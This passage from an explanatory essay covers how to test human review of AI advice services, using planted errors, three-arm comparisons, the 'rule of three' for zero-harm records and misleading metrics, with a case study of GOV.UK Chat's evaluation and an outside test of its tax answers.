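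Judging one person takes many planted errors. If a team catches 30 of 50, its true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If a single reviewer catches 6 of 10, the range is roughly 26% to 88%, which is too wide to show who needs training. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* reaches a similar conclusion about airport screeners, and recommends pooling results and using a large, representative set of images.

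### AI alone, a person alone, and both

Reviewers who catch most planted errors may still spoil good drafts or add nothing that users need. To find out whether reviewers improve the advice, the service has to compare advice on real cases from the AI alone, a person alone, and the two together. Independent experts should grade the advice without knowing which of the three produced it.

Suppose a service tests only the third arm and finds that 85% of its advice is right. The reviewer adds seven percentage points if the AI alone would have got 78% right, but takes seven away if it would have got 92% right. The service can't tell which is true, and will probably assume the reviewer helps.

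Testing a person with and without AI doesn't settle this either. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists made fewer errors overall with an AI system than without it. They also found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the AI's responses, which is a good reason not to let it work alone. But the trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the cardiologists improved on the AI's own answers.

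*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than students without one and than the model by itself, so both contributed something. In the caseworker experiment, people with an accurate chatbot did better than people alone but worse than the chatbot alone. Comparing only people with and without AI would have shown an improvement in both studies and missed this difference.

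A debt charity that doesn't want to send unchecked AI advice to anyone can still learn a lot about its safety net. It can save the software's draft before the reviewer opens it, and ask a second adviser to answer the same question without seeing the draft. Graders then compare the draft, the reviewed answer and the second adviser's answer, while the client receives only the reviewed one. Brodeur and colleagues similarly recorded AMIE's treatment plans and had doctors grade them, but never showed them to patients or the patients' doctors.

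Comparing three answers to the same case also saves effort. With separate groups, the charity would need about 680 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90%. When drafts are very poor, far fewer cases are needed to show the benefit of review. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

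Saved drafts can't show what users would have done with them. People may follow advice more readily if it comes from a person, or give up while waiting for one. To measure these effects, the charity has to randomly assign users to the three arms, which seems acceptable for low-stakes questions such as how long a credit card debt will take to pay off. It must then count everyone it assigned, including those who left without an answer. Otherwise a person-only service with a very long queue could look good because the results would include only the users who waited.

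### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Even a large trial will probably contain too few disasters to compare. A service may run for months without one, which will reassure its managers, but how much it should reassure them depends on how many cases it has handled.

If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

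(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications. The rule works well for more than 30 cases.

| Cases without harm | The true rate could still be up to (95% confidence) |
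|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

No safety stops occurred in AMIE's 100 clinic conversations, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a service with 200 conversations a day, that rate would mean six stops a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without an event. If one event occurs in those 3,000, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

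A record with no reported harm is weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a service would notice only half of the harm it causes, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

When the service measures how often it misses a user in danger, *n* is the number of users in danger, not the total number of conversations. If 1 user in 200 is in danger, its 3,000 conversations include only about 15 such users. Even if it handled all 15 correctly, it could still be missing up to 18% of users in danger. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 users in danger, all handled correctly, or about 60,000 conversations. The charity could write and run 300 prepared cases much sooner, though they would be less realistic.

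The rule also applies within groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for the side effects of medicines. If only 60 of the 3,000 users weren't fluent in English, and none of them had a recorded problem, the true rate of problems in that group could still be as high as 5%.

But 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the limit can mislead people who compare options. A new service with no harm in 100 cases has a limit of 3%, while an old one with 100 harms in 10,000 cases has a measured rate of 1%, but this doesn't show that the new service is more dangerous.

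### Measures that improve when the service gets worse

Managers of a running service usually watch a few numbers that are easy to collect, such as the approval rate. A rising approval rate may only mean that reviewers are rushing, as in the earlier example where recorded errors fell by half. Managers can check for this by planting errors in the drafts. If reviewers still catch 60% of them, the software has probably improved, but if they now catch only 30%, the drafts are probably as bad as before. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

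Experts' approval can mislead in the same way. Verily showed doctors the assistant's advice about when to seek help if symptoms got worse, and 94% of their ratings were favourable. According to Patwardhan's figures, these ratings covered only patients whom the assistant had not sent for immediate care. Those patients included all 28 who needed immediate care.

Satisfaction surveys usually reach people after they get an answer but before they find out whether it was right. A tenant who is wrongly told that they can skip the rent might therefore give the advice a high rating.

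The share of users who never reach a person is probably the most dangerous of these numbers, because it looks like a saving. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users need an adviser. If all 100 reach one, 90% of users never speak to a person. If long queues then make half of the 100 give up, the share rises to 95%, and a manager may report that the chatbot is resolving more cases.

A better measure is how long a user waits to reach a person after asking for one or triggering an escalation rule. The service should report the typical wait and the waits in the slowest tenth of cases, and count users who gave up as never having reached anyone.

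A test of the safety net should also find out what happened to users weeks later. A debt charity could contact a random sample of users after eight weeks and ask whether they still have their home, whether their arrears have grown and whether they claimed the benefits they were entitled to. The sample should include people who never asked for an adviser. Those in the worst trouble may be the hardest to reach, so the charity should report how many didn't reply.

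A service's overall success rate can look good even when it often fails a small group of users. If 95% of 900 fluent users get a good result but only 60% of 100 less fluent users do, the overall rate is still 91.5%. A service should therefore report separate results for users who are older, distressed or not fluent, and recruit more testers from any of these groups with too few. Studies sometimes exclude such people, as AMIE's clinic study did when it left out patients whose main language wasn't English and those seeking help with their mental health.

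### What GOV.UK Chat's evaluation measured

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the UK government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and officially launched it in the government's app in May 2026. It isn't meant to give advice, but people use it for questions about tax and benefits, where a wrong answer can cost them money.

GDS sensibly began with internal testing. Its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, in which colleagues tried to break the system, followed by a test with a dozen users and then one with 1,000. Two later pilots involved more than 10,000 people and 26,000 questions. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second.

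The system's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The standard was strict, and many answers failed because they covered only part of the question. The system answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% refers only to questions it answered, it answered about 79% of all in-scope questions accurately. GDS also counted 508 attempts to trick the system into a harmful reply, all of which failed. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of similar attempts could still succeed, and determined attackers will try new methods.

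Users' opinions hardly changed. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reports that 70% of users in the early test with 1,000 people found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied. The latest figures are 73% and 64%. The comparison is rough because the users were different, and the latest survey seems to have had only 45 responses, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Still, the comparison suggests that a satisfaction score is a poor way to detect a large change in accuracy.

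GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for the system: sticking to official content, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and avoiding inappropriate replies. None of them covers whether someone who needed a person reached one, or what happened to users later. Software also monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for people to review. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which the system couldn't offer. GDS says it is working on handovers to government departments. Its published results don't report separately on users who are older, distressed or less fluent.

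An outside test found some costly mistakes. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, put common questions to the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot correctly handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest. But the chatbot also said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax. This can be badly wrong, because the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they didn't have to repay their winter fuel payment. The limit is £35,000 of total income, and the user hadn't said whether they had other income. The answer suggested checking only after it had said "No", and a relieved pensioner might not read that far.

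LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS's 90%, though from a much smaller sample and only on tax. Neither of those users would have had an obvious reason to call a helpline. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the government hopes the chatbot will take pressure off its other services. If calls fall, the government will need to find out how many people didn't call because they got the right answer and how many because they didn't know they had a problem.

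### Signs of a safety net that exists only on paper

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for asylum, uses AI to summarise applicants' cases. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, the ministry's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Error rates in spot checks were higher than in the pilot. A small sample can be enough to estimate how often the software makes mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in any particular applicant's summary.

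Other services can look for these signs:

- Nobody knows what share of planted errors the reviewers catch.
- Reviewers approve drafts faster than anyone could read them.
- The button for a person leads to a phone number, and the user has to start again.
- Nobody has tested the route to a person at night or at a weekend.
- The service counts everyone who never reached a person as a success.
- The published error rate comes from a pilot, and the model has changed since.
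- No one has contacted a user a month later to ask what happened.
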